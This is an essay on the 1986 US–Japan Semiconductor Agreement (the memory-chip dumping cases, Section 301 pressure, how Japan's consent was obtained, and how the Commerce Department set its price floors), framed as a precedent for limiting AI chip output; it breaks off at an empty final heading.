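# The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement as a precedent for limiting AI chip output

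## The memory chip dispute and what was signed in 1986

The US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement was a five-year trade accord signed on 2 September 1986. Japan agreed to stop its firms exporting certain chips to the United States below prices that reflected their costs, to monitor the prices they charged in other countries, and to encourage Japanese companies to buy more foreign chips. In return, the United States suspended trade cases that could have led to heavy duties on Japanese exporters. A revised version without the price floors replaced the agreement in 1991 and lapsed in 1996.

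### Memory chips and what they cost to make

The dispute centred on memory chips, which store data. They made up 18% of American semiconductor purchases in 1985, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996). Two kinds matter for the agreement. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) holds data temporarily while a computer works on it. Erasable programmable read-only memory (EPROM) keeps data more permanently, though a user can erase and reprogram it. DRAMs accounted for 7% of the market and EPROMs for 3%.

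One firm's DRAM does the same job as another's, so makers compete hard on price. The chips come in generations named for the number of bits they hold: 1K (1,024 bits) in 1970, 4K in 1973, 16K in 1976, 64K in 1979, 256K in 1982 and 1M in 1985. Demand for an old generation collapses once the new one costs no more per bit. This happened to the 4K chip in 1978, and a firm without a 16K chip ready could lose its sales within months.

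A chip maker spends nearly all its money on research and a plant before it sells anything, and then has a few years to earn it back. The materials and labour in one more chip cost very little. When demand drops, a firm with a finished plant usually does better to keep producing at any price above this small running cost, because the difference helps recover what it has already spent. Its rivals do the same, so prices fall rather than output. Irwin notes that chip output kept growing rapidly even in the 1985 slump.

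Practice lowers costs too. As much as 90% of output can be defective early in a chip's life, but with experience the failure rate can fall below 10%. A bad chip costs as much to process as a good one, so a plant that goes from ten good chips in a hundred to ninety cuts the processing cost of each good chip to a ninth. Economists use the term learning curve for the way unit cost falls as a producer's cumulative output grows. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated the curve from the quarterly shipments of merchant DRAM makers (firms that sell chips to others) over 1974–92, covering seven generations of chips. Unit cost fell by about 20% on average each time cumulative output doubled. If the first unit costs C, the unit cost after Q units is therefore roughly C × Q^(−0.32), since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. A firm that goes from one million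 chips to eight million doubles its cumulative output three times, so its unit cost falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about half, of what it was.

An older figure of 28%, still cited in the literature, deserves less weight because it comes from average prices and total output for 1964–75, with no other controls. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate the rate at around 22% using data from 2004–2019, so the effect does not seem limited to the memory chips of the 1980s.

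Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one DRAM generation helped little with the next, and the effect was marginally significant in two generations out of seven. This casts some doubt on the American industry's claim at the time that firms learned how to make nearly everything else by making DRAMs, but it does not refute it, because the estimates compare DRAMs only with other DRAMs.

### Merchants, captives and the rise of Japan

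American chip producers had different interests in chip prices. Merchant producers such as Intel, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), National Semiconductor and Micron sold chips to other companies and wanted high prices. Captive producers made chips mainly for their own products. IBM, a captive producer, was the world's biggest semiconductor maker in the mid-1980s but still had to buy more chips on the open market, so it wanted low prices. Texas Instruments and Motorola sold chips and also used their own.

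The leading Japanese producers were large electronics companies, including NEC, Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu. They too used some of the chips they made and sold the rest. The ten largest accounted for 80% of Japan's chip production and half of its chip consumption.

In 1978 American firms had about 70% of world DRAM sales and Japanese firms less than 30%. By 1986 the American share had fallen to 20% and the Japanese share had risen to about 75%. *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (SHMJ), puts the Japanese share at 80% in 1987. Irwin attributes the shift mainly to investment. Japanese firms put roughly 28% of their sales into capital spending over 1978–85, against 16% for American firms, and their ties to large banks helped them keep building through recessions. American firms had been cautious about building new plants after the 1974–75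 recession and ran short of capacity when demand surged in 1977. Japanese entrants filled the gap and had 40% of the 16K market by 1979. Much the same happened with the 64K chip after the next downturn.

Quality also mattered. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative reported far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers heatedly denied this but later had to concede it. The strong dollar of the early 1980s also hurt them.

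It is harder to settle how much credit the Japanese state deserves. In 1976–79 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which would later carry out the 1986 agreement, ran a programme that put $200 million, along with interest-free loans, into joint research by the big chip makers. The American industry saw this as part of a campaign to capture the world market. Irwin calls the support modest at best, and in a shorter account, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996), he says that the industry's sympathisers had "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role. He was not neutral, having served in 1986–87 on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which was sceptical of the industry's case. But his later work with Klenow offers some support for his view. It found that Japanese firms moved down the learning curve no faster than others, so any cost advantage more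 likely came from higher volume, and therefore from investment. A subsidy could still have helped pay for that investment.

### The slump of 1985

American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984 and then fell 8% in 1985. Chip makers had built capacity for the boom, and the DRAM market shrank by about 60%. A 256K DRAM cost about $31 in the first quarter of 1984 and $3 by the middle of 1985. The price of the 64K chip fell from about $3 to 75 cents.

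Learning alone can hardly account for a 90% fall in price in fifteen months, even though buyers expect a new chip to get cheaper quickly. If learning cuts costs by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a fall that large would take about ten doublings, or a thousandfold rise in cumulative output. Margins must have collapsed too, as they did at the American merchant firms, where pretax income went from over 14% of sales in 1984 to a loss of nearly 10% in 1985. Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor gave up DRAMs for other products. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American merchants that kept making DRAMs, while IBM and AT&T went on making them for their own use.

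Japanese competition caused this less directly than the industry claimed. According to a government staff study that Irwin cites, weaker demand accounted for three-quarters of the 1985 fall in American chip companies' revenue, and lost market share for only a quarter. Japanese firms also had losses and layoffs. Anne Brunsdale, a member of the US International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have injured an American industry, pointed out that imports of Japanese DRAMs had dropped from 29.3% of American consumption in 1983 to 13.5% in 1985.

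However, the import figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because DRAMs trade in a single world market. As Irwin himself points out, extra Japanese output lowers the price an American producer can charge wherever the chips end up. The three-quarters estimate covers all semiconductors, and American firms had lost far more ground in DRAMs than in most other lines. The collapse in demand explains why so many firms left in 1985, and years of heavier Japanese investment largely explain why most of them were American.

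### The complaints

Five executives from merchant firms founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977. In 1982 it admitted IBM and other captive producers to gain influence in Washington, and after that it had to find positions that both sellers and buyers of chips could accept.

The SIA's members could not agree on dumping. In trade law, dumping means exporting below the home-market price or below a calculated cost of production, whether or not the exporter intends to ruin anyone. A chip maker in a slump may well sell below full average cost because idle plant earns nothing. Captive producers did not want to pay duties on the chips they bought, and the SIA never filed a dumping complaint. But individual firms could file, and Micron, then outside the association, brought the first case, over 64K DRAMs. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed with one on EPROMs. The Commerce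 Department then took the unusual step of opening a third case itself, on DRAMs of 256K and above.

The SIA could unite behind the other grievance, access to the Japanese market. It filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose sanctions for foreign practices it judges unfair. The SIA argued that American producers had 83% of their home market and 55% of the European one but only 11% of Japan's, and that their share in Japan had barely changed since the country lifted its formal import restrictions in 1975. The evidence was circumstantial, and economists inside the administration objected that the SIA had identified no current Japanese policy that kept American chips out. It had pointed only to Japanese companies that made their own chips, as IBM and AT&T also did, or bought from longtime suppliers.

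By the summer of 1986 Japan faced near-certain duties in the dumping cases and possible sanctions under Section 301, and it settled.

### The text

The *Arrangement concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), which the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) circulated to its members that November, has three parts.

The first concerns market access. Japan's government promised to "impress upon" Japanese chip producers and users the need to take advantage of the openings for foreign suppliers. It also agreed to set up an organisation to help foreign firms sell in Japan and to promote long-term ties between those firms and Japanese buyers. Both governments expected access to improve in a "gradual and steady" way. This part of the text contains no figure. The later disputed 20% market share appears only in a confidential side letter.

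Part II, on dumping, provides for suspending the cases on EPROMs and on DRAMs of 256K and above once the Commerce Department and the Japanese companies had completed separate suspension agreements. Under those agreements, the department would calculate a minimum price for each firm. Japanese exporters also had to give MITI their costs and export prices, product by product, for a wider list of chips that included microprocessors. If the US government believed that a firm was selling in the United States below its "company-specific fair value", it could call for immediate consultations, which were limited to 14 days unless both sides agreed to extend them. Japan would then take "appropriate actions available under laws and regulations in Japan" to prevent such exports. The commitment on sales to third countries was weaker. Japan would monitor costs and prices "as appropriate", but the text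 does not expressly require it to act on the results.

The general provisions in Part III required regular consultations, at least three a year at first and two a year later. If the arrangement was not meeting its objectives, either government could ask for emergency talks, and if those failed, it could withdraw on 60 days' notice. Each government would carry out its side under its own laws.

The text sets no limit on output, exports or capacity. It comes closest in Part I, where both governments declare "every intention to refrain from policies or programs which stimulate inordinate increases" in production capacity. That sentence gives no number, and it covers only government encouragement of new plants, so a company could still build one with its own money.

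Japan signed a commitment about prices, although MITI went on to restrict quantities. Later summaries can blur this distinction. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020), for example, describes the suspension agreement as trade-law language for a voluntary export restraint that limited Japanese sales, which is a fair account of what happened in practice.

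Sources also disagree on when the agreement was to end. *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (Reagan, 1986) gives 31 March 1991, but the signed text gives 31 July 1991. The later date fits the timing of the successor agreement, which also ran for five years and expired on 31 July 1996, according to the USITC's *International Economic Review* (1996). Japan refused to renew the successor agreement on the same terms. Two days after it lapsed, the governments settled on a looser arrangement that left the collection of market data to the two industries.

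| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | The SIA files its Section 301 petition (14 June); Micron files the 64K DRAM case (24 June) | Irwin |
| 30 September 1985 | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor file the EPROM case | Irwin |
| December 1985 | The Commerce Department opens its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above | Irwin |
| 30 July 1986 | Negotiators reach agreement shortly before midnight | Irwin |
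| 2 September 1986 | The two governments sign | GATT |
| 17 April 1987 | The United States imposes 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, citing breaches | Irwin |
| 1988 | A GATT panel rules against Japan's monitoring of export prices in third countries | Irwin |
| 4 June 1991 | The governments agree a new five-year text, which drops the price floors and keeps the market-access provisions | Irwin |
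| 31 July 1996 | The 1991 agreement expires | USITC |
| 2 August 1996 | The governments reach a successor agreement in Vancouver | USITC |

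## How Japan's consent was obtained

Japan signed in 1986 under pressure, meaning that it agreed because the United States had made refusal worse. When a government already prefers signing a deal to refusing it, the two sides share a purpose and only have to settle the wording. If it would rather refuse, the other side can offer benefits for signing or threaten harm for refusing. A government that signs for the benefits wants the deal to last, whereas one that signs to avoid harm has reason to do no more than it must.

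Many deals mix threats and benefits, and whether an offer counts as a benefit or as the removal of a threat can depend on the baseline. In 1986 the United States offered to suspend two dumping cases and close a Section 301 investigation. This was a benefit to Japan compared with its position the day before the signing, but compared with the spring of 1985, before anyone had filed a complaint, it only removed a harm that the Americans had created. The earlier date is the better baseline because the two governments had already held talks about chips in 1982 and 1983, and those talks give some idea of what Japan would agree to when American negotiators could not threaten it.

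### What Japan agreed to in 1982 and 1983

Chip prices had also fallen steeply in 1981, prompting complaints from American producers. According to Irwin, Lionel Olmer, the Commerce Department official in charge of the dumping laws, warned MITI that his department was inclined to monitor Japanese prices. MITI passed the warning on, and Japanese firms shipped less to the United States. Months later the US Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into reports that the Japanese were colluding to raise prices. Nothing came of the investigation, but MITI had now seen the Justice Department investigate a restraint that the Commerce Department had encouraged.

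Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who took part in the formal talks that followed, recalled in his book *Trading Places* (1988) that other agencies would not let the American negotiators ask for a market share, collect data on prices or even hint at retaliation. In November 1983 the two sides agreed that Japan should encourage its chip users to give American suppliers more opportunities. MITI's negotiator added in a confidential note that the ministry would encourage the biggest users to buy more American chips, but Japan promised nothing about prices.

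The public wording on market access in 1986 was hardly stronger than this. The new elements were the commitments on price and a confidential side letter with a figure for foreign sales. Pressure probably explains much of the difference, but the market had also changed. Demand was booming at the end of 1983, while by 1986 Japanese producers had suffered a year of heavy losses and had their own reasons to want higher prices.

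### The Section 301 petition

The SIA had considered a Section 301 case in 1982, but William Brock, then the US Trade Representative (the president's chief trade negotiator), advised against it because the evidence looked weak. In 1984 Congress amended the law, with the SIA's support, so that an "unreasonable" foreign practice could include anything that denied American firms "fair and equitable market opportunities". The SIA no longer had to find a formal trade barrier.

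The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its petition in June 1985, at an estimated cost of $900,000. Intel and AMD had supported a draft that called for restraints on Japanese chips if talks failed. IBM and other large buyers objected, so the final version recommended sanctions only if they left American users with enough chips. The US Trade Representative had 45 days to decide whether to accept the petition and could reject it simply because it might cause political trouble. Clayton Yeutter, the new Trade Representative, accepted it after 27 days.

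Yeutter had political reasons to accept the petition. The trade deficit was growing, and the administration wanted to head off a bill in Congress that would have forced the president to impose sanctions on countries with large trade surpluses. A case about opening Japan's market let the administration look tough without closing the American market. Accepting the petition also made the government a party to the dispute, so a failed negotiation would damage its credibility as well as the industry's hopes.

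Still, this threat was fairly weak, because sanctions under Section 301 required a decision by the president, who might well prefer to avoid a fight with an ally.

### The dumping cases

Dumping cases left the president much less room. The Commerce Department first compares an exporter's American price with a "fair" price, which it may have to construct from the exporter's costs. It then expresses the gap as a margin:

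margin = (fair price − American price) ÷ American price

If a chip sells for $2 and the Commerce Department puts the fair price at $3, the dumping margin is 50% and the duty is $1. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) rules separately on injury. The duties take effect if both bodies make final findings against the exporter. The process takes roughly 280 days. According to Irwin, the department "virtually always finds dumping", while the commission is somewhat less predictable. An exporter therefore has a strong incentive to settle before the process ends, whatever it thinks of the merits.

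Micron's case over 64K DRAMs, which named NEC, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and Oki, reached a final ruling at the end of May 1986, when the ITC found injury by four votes to two. The 64K chip was an old product by then, so these duties alone could do only limited damage. But the vote made it very likely that the ITC would also find injury in the larger case over newer DRAMs.

Prestowitz had proposed that the Commerce Department open that larger case itself because, he wrote, "shock treatment was needed in order to get some negotiating leverage." The Treasury had started several steel cases while it administered the dumping law, before 1979, so he was not quite right when he wrote that the government had never used this power before. A cabinet-level group argued over the proposal and then let it go ahead. The case covered the 256K chip and every later generation, so it threatened products that Japanese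 firms had barely begun to sell.

The case made more sense as a way to get Japan to negotiate than as help for American DRAM makers. It made little sense as help because few of those makers were left, a point some electronics firms raised with Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office. The office's *Observations on the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement* (1987) reports that these firms called the case "ill-advised" because it could raise the price of chips for American electronics makers but not for their Japanese competitors.

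The Commerce Department announced its preliminary margins on EPROMs and the newer DRAMs in March 1986. Irwin gives these figures:

| Product | Stage | Range of margins | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPROMs | Preliminary, March 1986 | 21.7% to 188.0% | not given |
| DRAMs of 256K and above | Preliminary, March 1986 | 19.8% to 108.72% | 39.68% |
| 64K DRAMs | Final, April 1986 | 11.87% to 35.34% | 20.75% |

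For EPROMs, the department put the fair price at up to 2.88 times the actual price. Importers also immediately had to post a bond to cover the possible duties under the preliminary findings.

Kaufman and Irwin disagree about how much these margins reveal about Japanese conduct. Kaufman's law journal comment, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, treats dumping below manufacturing cost as beyond dispute and cites margins as high as 180%. Irwin is much more doubtful. The constructed price had to include a profit of at least 8%, so a firm could make money and still have a dumping margin. In the 64K case, the only Japanese firm with verifiable profit figures had earned more than 8% on its sales in the first half of 1985, and the department assumed that the other firms should have earned the same. Prices were collapsing, so some firms probably did sell below full cost, but the margins are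 poor evidence of how far below. This hardly mattered for the negotiations, since a duty costs an exporter the same whether or not the calculation behind it is sound.

### MITI's first offer

*The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (Hart 1987) reports that MITI officials met American industry representatives in January 1986, before any of the March figures came out, and proposed floor prices for Japanese chips sold in the United States. Irwin describes the offer as a price floor or a related restraint on shipments to the American market.

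The American firms rejected the proposed floor prices because they covered only sales to the United States. Japanese firms could have kept selling cheaply everywhere else, making the United States what the industry called a "high-price island". American computer makers would then have had a reason to move production to countries where chips were cheap, and American chip makers would have faced even more Japanese competition in Europe and Asia as exporters sent their surplus there. The companies also told MITI that floor prices would break antitrust law. This objection seems weaker, because they welcomed official price floors six months later, although minimum prices that the Commerce Department sets under a statute are legally safer than ones that companies arrange with a foreign ministry.

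After the refusal, the rest of the negotiation was about whether Japan would make specific promises on third-country markets and access to its own market. MITI and the Japanese producers' association, the Electronic Industries Association of Japan (EIAJ), wanted to end all the cases without those promises, but the SIA considered them the essential part of any deal. MITI also approached some SIA members directly, perhaps hoping to split the association, and made an offer on access that covered only Japan's five largest chip users. The SIA rejected that offer too.

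The SIA had unusual control over the American position. Irwin writes that the Trade Representative's office essentially wanted any agreement that would satisfy the industry. Only officials could attend the formal sessions in Washington, but SIA representatives often sat in an adjacent room and told the negotiators what they could accept. MITI's chief working-level negotiator was Makoto Kuroda. *Section 301 and the United States-Japan Economic Relationship* (Patrick 1990) describes him as "unusually frank and at times combative".

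### Why the deadline made the threat credible

In May 1986 the House of Representatives voted 408–5 to recommend that the administration retaliate if it could not get an agreement on market access. The vote did not bind the president, but it indicated that Congress would support retaliation and might pass something harsher if he did not act. Kaufman writes that the vote and the findings against Japanese firms "pushed Japan to the bargaining table". This does not fit the dates very well, because MITI had been negotiating since January. The March margins and the May vote can only help explain why MITI later went beyond its first offer.

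In late June Michael Smith, Yeutter's deputy, told the Japanese that the cabinet was ready to retaliate if there was no deal. Irwin writes that this was apparently a bluff, though a highly credible one. Prestowitz says that Smith was partly trying to scare the Japanese, but that nobody will ever know how the cabinet would have voted. The administration did impose sanctions the following April, which makes the threat look less like a bluff, but by then it was defending an agreement it had already signed.

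MITI could hardly have dismissed Smith's threat, because proceedings that could impose part of the punishment were already under way. The Commerce Department's final findings were due on 30 July for EPROMs and 1 August for the newer DRAMs, and the ITC's final votes were to follow in September. The Section 301 deadline had moved from 1 July to 31 July.

Duties on memory chips would have raised costs for American computer makers, and Irwin thinks that nobody, except possibly Micron, wanted them. A threat that would hurt both sides is usually easy to doubt, and if the president had needed to order the duties personally, MITI could reasonably have waited for him to back down. But the duties would follow from the findings of the Commerce Department and an independent commission unless an agreement stopped the process first. American negotiators could therefore truthfully tell MITI that if the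 talks failed, the duties would probably take effect without any action by the White House.

The two legal routes also made up for each other's weaknesses. The dumping duties were close to certain but applied only to particular chips sold in the United States. Section 301 sanctions were uncertain but could apply to any Japanese product, including the chipmakers' products unrelated to memory chips.

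Both sides had some control over the deadlines. The American government had started one of the dumping cases itself to gain leverage, and the General Accounting Office notes that the July and August dates were extensions requested by the Japanese manufacturers. But without a settlement, neither negotiating team could count on stopping the cases. They reached agreement late on 30 July. The next day, in the determination that closed the SIA's case, Reagan formally accepted the deal as "an appropriate and feasible response" to Japan's practices, using the wording of the statute.

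### Divisions in Washington

Japan's best hope of refusing without punishment was its friends in the Reagan administration. The Japanese had little chance of winning over Congress, so they concentrated on the State Department and the National Security Council, where officials had long been reluctant to call an ally an unfair trader. Those officials had prevailed as recently as January 1985, when Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger talked Reagan out of demanding that Japan set targets for its imports of manufactured goods.

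This time the State Department did little to defend Japan. Alan Cranston, a senator from California, where much of the chip industry was based, arranged meetings between Shultz and the SIA, whose charts of the low American share in Japan apparently persuaded him. Prestowitz considered the State Department's shift "the critical change", as Japan had lost its most senior protector in the cabinet. It is hard to know how much the charts contributed to the shift, since pressure from Congress was also growing.

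The security agencies did not unite in support of the industry either, even though its supporters often invoked national defence. The Central Intelligence Agency worried about dependence on foreign chips. The Defense Department stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials wanted cheap Japanese components and good relations with an important ally. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan. In cabinet-level meetings, Yeutter, the trade official, sometimes argued that chips were a matter of national security, while the National Security Advisor argued that they were not.

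Economists at the budget office and the Council of Economic Advisers feared that an agreement would create a worldwide cartel, with governments fixing prices and dividing up markets. They could make this argument against Section 301 sanctions, because the cabinet would discuss them, but they had far less chance of blocking a dumping case once it had begun. By the summer, Irwin writes, the administration had reached a broad consensus that it needed some kind of chip agreement, though its members disagreed about why.

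### Whether "extracted" is fair

Irwin concludes that Japan "largely capitulated" and writes that the United States "forced Japan" to end dumping. A paper from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, also describes Washington as having forced special trade arrangements on Japan. Both are critics of the policy and may be inclined to stress the coercion. But representatives of the chip companies that benefited told the General Accounting Office that the agreement was "unexpectedly successful" in scope, because it covered sales in the United States, sales in third countries and access to the Japanese market together.

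The agreement's wording suggests that Japan did not fully capitulate. MITI had set out to avoid specific promises on third-country markets and on access to Japan's own market, and the loose public wording on both shows that it largely succeeded. American officials believed they had obtained firm commitments on both, but MITI later denied that it was responsible for preventing dumping in third countries.

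MITI also gained from the deal. To keep the price commitment, it had to collect cost data from the companies and guide their output, which gave it more influence over them. Irwin says the ministry saw production cuts as a step towards an official recession cartel, in which the companies would coordinate production and investment. There were reports that some MITI officials were secretly pleased by the 1987 sanctions, because these showed the companies that they should listen to the ministry. The price commitment was attractive to the companies from the beginning, since they would keep the money from higher export prices, whereas a duty would go to the US Treasury. They later made large profits from higher chip prices.

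Japan could have profited from the agreement even if it signed under duress. Whether it consented freely depends on what it wanted and expected in July 1986, and the big rise in DRAM prices came only in 1988, when computer demand surged. If MITI had wanted worldwide price controls for their own sake, it could have proposed them in January, but it offered a price floor on sales to the United States and resisted going further.

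"Extracted" is therefore a good description of Japan's commitments on third countries and market access, which MITI opposed and accepted only as the deadline approached. It fits the floor on American sales less well, because MITI proposed something like that itself. But MITI did so with three dumping cases already open, and it had shown in 1982 that a warning alone could be enough to reduce exports.

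### The government's consent and the firms' consent

The private companies that made and priced Japan's chips gave their own consent, which was narrower than their government's. According to the General Accounting Office, the US and Japanese governments signed the overall agreement, while each Japanese company in the suspended dumping cases signed only its own suspension agreement with the Commerce Department.

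Those company agreements covered sales to the United States. Only Japan's government made the promises about third countries and purchases of foreign chips. The companies had not signed any commitment to produce less.

The pressure also varied between companies. Hart reports that the preliminary dumping margins on DRAMs exceeded 100% for NEC and Mitsubishi, while the lowest margin in the case was under 20%. A firm with a low margin had much less to fear from duties and might have preferred to risk them, but MITI was negotiating for the whole industry. The EIAJ had strenuously opposed any guaranteed share for foreign chips, and according to Irwin, it felt abandoned by MITI. Some of the resentment has lasted. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd “20% Share Problem”* criticizes the American demand in its title.

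According to Kaufman, Japanese companies needed MITI's approval for import and export licences and for financing, so its guidance was optional in theory but "binding for all practical purposes". On that view, once MITI had agreed, the firms had in effect agreed too. Irwin is less sure, and suggests that feeling abandoned may be why the companies were slow to follow the ministry's instructions.

The first months of the agreement fit Irwin's account better. The General Accounting Office reported that by April 1987 Japanese companies were respecting the minimum prices on their American sales. In third countries, Japanese chips were often still selling well below full cost, and the American share of Japan's market had not grown. The promise that the companies themselves had signed was therefore being kept better than those that only their government had made. Their signatures may not be the whole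 reason, because the Commerce Department could audit a company's costs and revive the duties if it undercut the minimum price in the United States, but had no such power over a dealer who bought chips in Tokyo and resold them in Hong Kong.

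## How a price floor restricts output

The Commerce Department set a minimum price, called the foreign market value (FMV), for each Japanese chip maker. A minimum price can reduce production because customers buy fewer chips at higher prices. The size of the reduction depends on what the company would have charged otherwise, which in 1986 was often less than the full cost of making the chip.

### How the Commerce Department set the floor

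Antidumping officials normally treat the exporter's home price as the fair one. This did not work well for memory chips, because prices in Japan had collapsed too. In the 64K DRAM case, the Commerce Department examined sales from the first half of 1985 and found that some Japanese firms were selling below cost even at home. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the department replaced some of these home prices with a "constructed value", which approximated the average total cost of a chip, including depreciation and past research.

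The suspension agreements turned this kind of calculation into a quarterly routine. Exporters agreed to report all their American sales, along with their actual and anticipated costs, Irwin writes. The department then worked out a cost for each product, added a profit and told the company its minimum price. Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, gives the formula as the weighted-average cost over the reporting period plus 8%:

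FMV = average unit cost × 1.08

Unit cost here includes much more than the materials and labour in one chip. Bartl takes the formula from accounting rules appended to the arrangement, which the two governments wrote for the wider list of chips that MITI was to monitor. In the text that GATT circulated, the rules start with manufacturing cost, which covers wafer processing, assembly and testing, with an allowance for chips that fail at each stage. Companies then had to add general expenses, such as selling, interest and research, of at least 10% of manufacturing cost, followed by profit. With 10% for general expenses and 8% for profit, a chip that cost $2.00 to manufacture had a minimum fair price of $2.00 × 1.10 × 1.08, or about $2.38, even if the company's real overheads were lower.

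Two of the rules would tend to raise the floor in a slump. Companies had to count the cost of idle production lines and spread each quarter's semiconductor research spending over that quarter's semiconductor sales. When demand was weak, the same spending was spread over fewer chips. According to Irwin, American merchant firms used over 70% of their capacity in 1984 and under 45% in 1985. A drop of that size raises the plant cost per chip by more than half. In an open market, idle plants push prices down, so a cost-based floor is most restrictive when companies most want to cut prices.

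Each company's floor was based on its own costs. Irwin explains that this was meant to leave low-cost producers free to cut prices, which a single floor would have prevented. Since DRAMs are almost interchangeable, a company with a floor of $2.50 could take most of the orders from one with a floor of $3.00 until its own plants were full. A company that reduced its costs would also get a lower floor in a later quarter. This preserved some competition, but a company had to cut its costs before it could cut its prices. Hart reports that by the autumn of 1986 Japanese firms were already complaining that the paperwork raised their costs and that stable prices would weaken the incentive to innovate.

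Japanese exporters had good reason to respect the price floors. The threat of revived duties was most direct for EPROMs. Bartl writes that American firms had the EPROM investigation completed despite the settlement, with duties of 60.1% to 188%, so that the Commerce Department could impose them immediately if it found dumping. Under the arrangement, a suspension agreement might also end if its coverage fell below 85%, so the system needed nearly all the large exporters to take part.

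### Why the first floors were so high

The Commerce Department issued its first FMVs in August 1986, before the formal signing. Irwin writes that the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled by late September. Hart reports a rise from $2.25 to about $5.00. Bartl says chips under the FMV system initially rose to three or four times their earlier price. The higher multiples may reflect asking prices rather than what customers paid. An executive at the computer maker Tandem recalled that some suppliers had warned of DRAM prices rising as much as eightfold.

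Irwin blames old production data, which overstate the cost of a chip that is getting cheaper to make. Suppose a company's cumulative output doubles between the period the department measures and the quarter in which the floor applies. At the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow estimated, the company's cost per chip falls to 80% of the old figure. A floor set at 108% of the old cost is then 35% above the new cost (1.08 ÷ 0.8 = 1.35).

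The General Accounting Office's explanation was instead that Japanese manufacturers had at first refused to provide cost data. Both explanations can be true, because a department without new figures has to use older or second-hand ones. NEC had already withheld its accounts during the dumping investigation because, its spokesman said, it made only a small part of Japan's chip sales in the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1986). A later case suggests how much missing data can matter. In 1992 the department used an American petitioner's information to calculate a preliminary dumping margin of 87.40% for Samsung, the South Korean chip maker. After the Korean firms supplied their own production costs, Samsung's final margin was 0.74%.

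The first FMVs shocked American chip buyers. According to Irwin, they had seen the high dumping margins as a bargaining tool and never expected them to take effect. A spokesman for one electronics firm told the General Accounting Office that he thought no American sales had taken place at the first FMVs, because firms had found other suppliers abroad. If he was right, the near doubling reflects the level of the price floors more than what American companies paid.

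The SIA and the American Electronics Association, which represented many chip buyers, gave the Commerce Department better data, and prices fell after it revised the floors in October, though it is not clear how far. Irwin puts the price of a 256K DRAM at about $2.20 at the end of 1986, while Hart gives about $4 three months later. Irwin's figure may include cheap chips from outside the FMV system, but neither source explains the difference.

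### Forward pricing

Even an accurate FMV would have ruled out forward pricing, which is pricing below current average cost in the expectation that volume will bring costs down. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argues in *Mismanaged Trade* (1996) that American antidumping law failed to allow for it. Hart's review of the book, "Flawed Policy" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997), gives the example of Texas Instruments, which priced its scientific calculators below average cost in the early 1970s to win customers from Hewlett-Packard and made money later, when its costs had fallen and prices had stabilised.

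When a company has a steep learning curve, each chip it makes gives it experience that makes later chips cheaper. The real cost of one more chip is therefore its running cost minus the savings on future production. A price floor based on current average cost leaves those savings out. Bartl cites Flamm's complaint that the Commerce Department ignored the learning curve when it set fair prices. The companies did report anticipated costs, so the department could have made some allowance for learning, but a floor that covers the current quarter's full cost plus 8% still prevents companies from selling early chips at a loss.

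This was a bigger problem for new chips than for old ones, because high early failure rates make a new chip cost far more to produce than it will a year or two later. That may be why American computer and electronics firms were, according to Hart, especially anxious to keep the 1M DRAM out of the FMV system.

### Normal competition or deeper pockets

Flamm considers Japanese pricing in the mid-1980s "a predictable outcome of normal market forces". Forward pricing can be profitable even if every rival stays in business, because the later profit comes from lower costs. Predatory pricing also involves selling below cost, but it is profitable only if rivals leave and the survivor can then raise its prices. The FTC concluded in its 64K case filing, *Posthearing Brief of the Federal Trade Commission* (1986), that a predatory strategy in the American DRAM market was unlikely. It added that no other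 party had challenged this conclusion.

A better objection, which does not depend on predatory intent, is that when companies charge less than their current costs, one whose factories are as efficient as anyone's can still fail because its lenders are less patient. Each company needs money to cover its losses until its costs come down. Bartl points out that the Japanese firms' banks lent to them at low interest rates, an advantage that their much smaller American competitors lacked. He cites an estimate that the Japanese firms lost $4 billion in the mid-1980s.

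Bartl also describes a memo in which Hitachi told its American salespeople to keep cutting prices by 10% until they won certain accounts, and guaranteed their profits. This looks more like a fight for customers than a calculation about future costs, but the memo is consistent with either explanation, because a company needs volume to move down the learning curve and can get it by taking accounts from rivals.

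Forward pricing is a plausible defence for the 256K and 1M chips, which had much of their production ahead of them in 1985. It explains little about the 64K chip, which had been on sale since 1979 and had few doublings of output left. The FTC quotes testimony that a 64K DRAM cost $1 to $1.25 to make and market in the summer of 1985, when the price was about 75 cents. The slump explains that gap better than forward pricing does.

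Flamm proposes that antidumping officials compare prices with marginal cost, the cost of making one more chip, instead of average cost. This would allow both forward pricing and sales below full cost in a slump. But he admits that good data on marginal cost are hard to find, and Hart doubts that the Commerce Department would do better than Flamm did.

The argument about access to capital helps explain which companies survived, but it is a weak justification for the DRAM floor because so few American DRAM makers were left to protect. The case for the EPROM floor was stronger because American companies were still making those chips and could lose more market share.

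### Floors, export restraints and output caps

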